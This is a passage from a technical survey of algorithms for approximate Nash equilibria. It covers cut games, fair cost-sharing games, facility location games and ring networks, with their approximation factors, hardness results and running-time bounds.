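The algorithm can start from any state. It sorts players into blocks by U, each spanning a factor of 480n/ε², and settles them in overlapping pairs, like the block algorithm for congestion games. Players in the heavier block make single moves that multiply their payoff by slightly more than 2.7371. Players in the lighter block make the same single moves, and also make joint moves whenever the program finds a positive value. The joint moves bring the lighter block's stretch below the threshold for single moves before that block's turn to settle. Once a player is fixed, later phases can reduce its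 payoff by at most a fraction ε/12.

The algorithm finds a (2.7371 + ε)-approximate equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 1/n. Each player then gets at least about 26.8 per cent of its edge weight, compared with 25 per cent under the earlier algorithms. The running time is polynomial, but with 100 players and ε = 0.1 the bound is 4 · 10^15 joint moves, each chosen as the best of about 9 · 10^12 random roundings.

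With minor changes, the algorithm also works for party affiliation games, in which some edges add to their endpoints' utilities when both endpoints are on the same side. Caragiannis and Jiang suggest that other rotations or more sophisticated rounding might lower the factor, which they consider still far from that of near-exact equilibria. They also propose looking for hardness results, perhaps by strengthening the existing ones for graphs in which every vertex has few edges. As of late 2026, their factor still appears to be the best known for cut games.

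### When costs fall with load

In a fair cost-sharing game, the users of a resource r split its fixed price a_r equally, so k users add a_r · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k) to the potential. If all players have the same strategies, an exact equilibrium is easy to find whenever the cheapest strategy is, because everyone choosing that strategy is an equilibrium. In general the problem is PLS-complete. Vasilis Syrgkanis proved this for directed networks, and Bilò, Flammini and colleagues (2021) later proved it for undirected ones in *Computing approximate Nash equilibria in network congestion games with polynomially decreasing cost functions*.

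Both proofs start from cut games. Each edge of weight w becomes two resources of price 2w, and the strategies are arranged so that the endpoints share a resource exactly when they are on opposite sides of the cut. A player then pays w for each edge in the cut and 2w for each edge outside it. The total is 2U − u, where U is the weight of all the player's edges and u is the weight of those in the cut. This lies between U and 2U, so every state is a 2-approximate equilibrium. But in a 1.36-approximate equilibrium, each player has at least 27.1 per cent of its edge weight in the cut, so a polynomial-time algorithm that found one in every cost-sharing game would improve on the result of Caragiannis and Jiang.

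One reason the block algorithm does not carry over, as Bilò, Flammini and colleagues point out, is that fixing some players changes the type of game. A linear cost stays linear when z users are fixed. But when a price a is split equally among k movers and z fixed users, each pays a/(z+k), which is no longer a fixed price divided by k.

The more serious reason is that the potential of an equilibrium can be far above the minimum. Suppose 100 players each choose between a resource of price 100 and one of price 1. If all of them choose the first, each pays 1 and would also pay 1 by switching alone to the second, so this is an exact equilibrium. Its potential is 100 times the minimum. With n players the stretch can be n, and the block algorithm's factor has to exceed the stretch. But a factor of n requires no search. If every player picks the strategy with the lowest total price, each pays at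 most that total and would pay at least 1/n of it with any other strategy.

### Cost-sharing games with better guarantees

Although random noise on the prices makes improvement moves fast on average, only a few worst-case results go beyond this trivial factor. Giannakopoulos mentions just one class with an efficient algorithm, metric facility location games with uniform costs. *On Pure and (approximate) Strong Equilibria of Facility Location Games* (Hansen and Telelis, 2008) describes the general model, in which each player chooses a location for a facility, pays its own connection cost, and splits the installation cost with everyone who chose the same location. In the metric case, connection costs behave like distances, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The paper also shows that e-approximate strong equilibria exist, in which no group of players can switch together and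 cut every member's cost by more than a factor of e (about 2.718).

Bilò, Flammini and colleagues added ring networks, where each player connects two nodes and can go either way round. Here the plain improvement procedure is an FPTAS. Let W be the total price of the ring and c the price of a player's cheaper direction. If c is at most (W − c)/n, the player never leaves that direction once it has chosen it, because the other costs at least as much even when all n players share it. For every other player, c is more than W/(n+1), so its cost is always more than W/(n(n+1)). Each α-move by such a player lowers the potential by at least a fraction 1 − 1/α of that amount, and the potential never exceeds W · (1 + ln n). These players therefore make at most

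α · n(n+1) · (1 + ln n) / (α − 1)

moves, whatever the prices. With 10 players and α = 1.1, that is about 4,000.

For general networks, the algorithm relies on players being able to pay for edges they do not need. It groups players by the price of their cheapest strategy and makes each player a permanent user of every resource that is far cheaper than its own group's strategies. This adds little to the player's cost, but it gives the cheap resources many users who never leave. The price per user then barely changes when others move, so most players with low costs have no reason to switch. The number of groups whose players ever move is proportional to log n/log γ, where γ is the chosen tolerance.

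The resulting approximation factor is γ(1 + 1/n) if players can compute exact best responses, and the running time is (nm)^O(log n/log γ). With 1,000 players, log n/log γ is about 72 for γ = 1.1 and about 2 for γ = 32. The algorithm therefore takes quasi-polynomial time to reach a constant factor and polynomial time to reach a factor of n^δ, for any fixed δ > 0.

If players must connect three or more nodes, computing a best response is NP-hard. An algorithm for approximate equilibria must then also approximate best responses, because an approximate equilibrium of a one-player game is an approximate best response. Under standard assumptions, this rules out approximation factors below the order of log n in directed networks. If each player connects only two nodes, best responses are shortest paths, so this limit does not apply.
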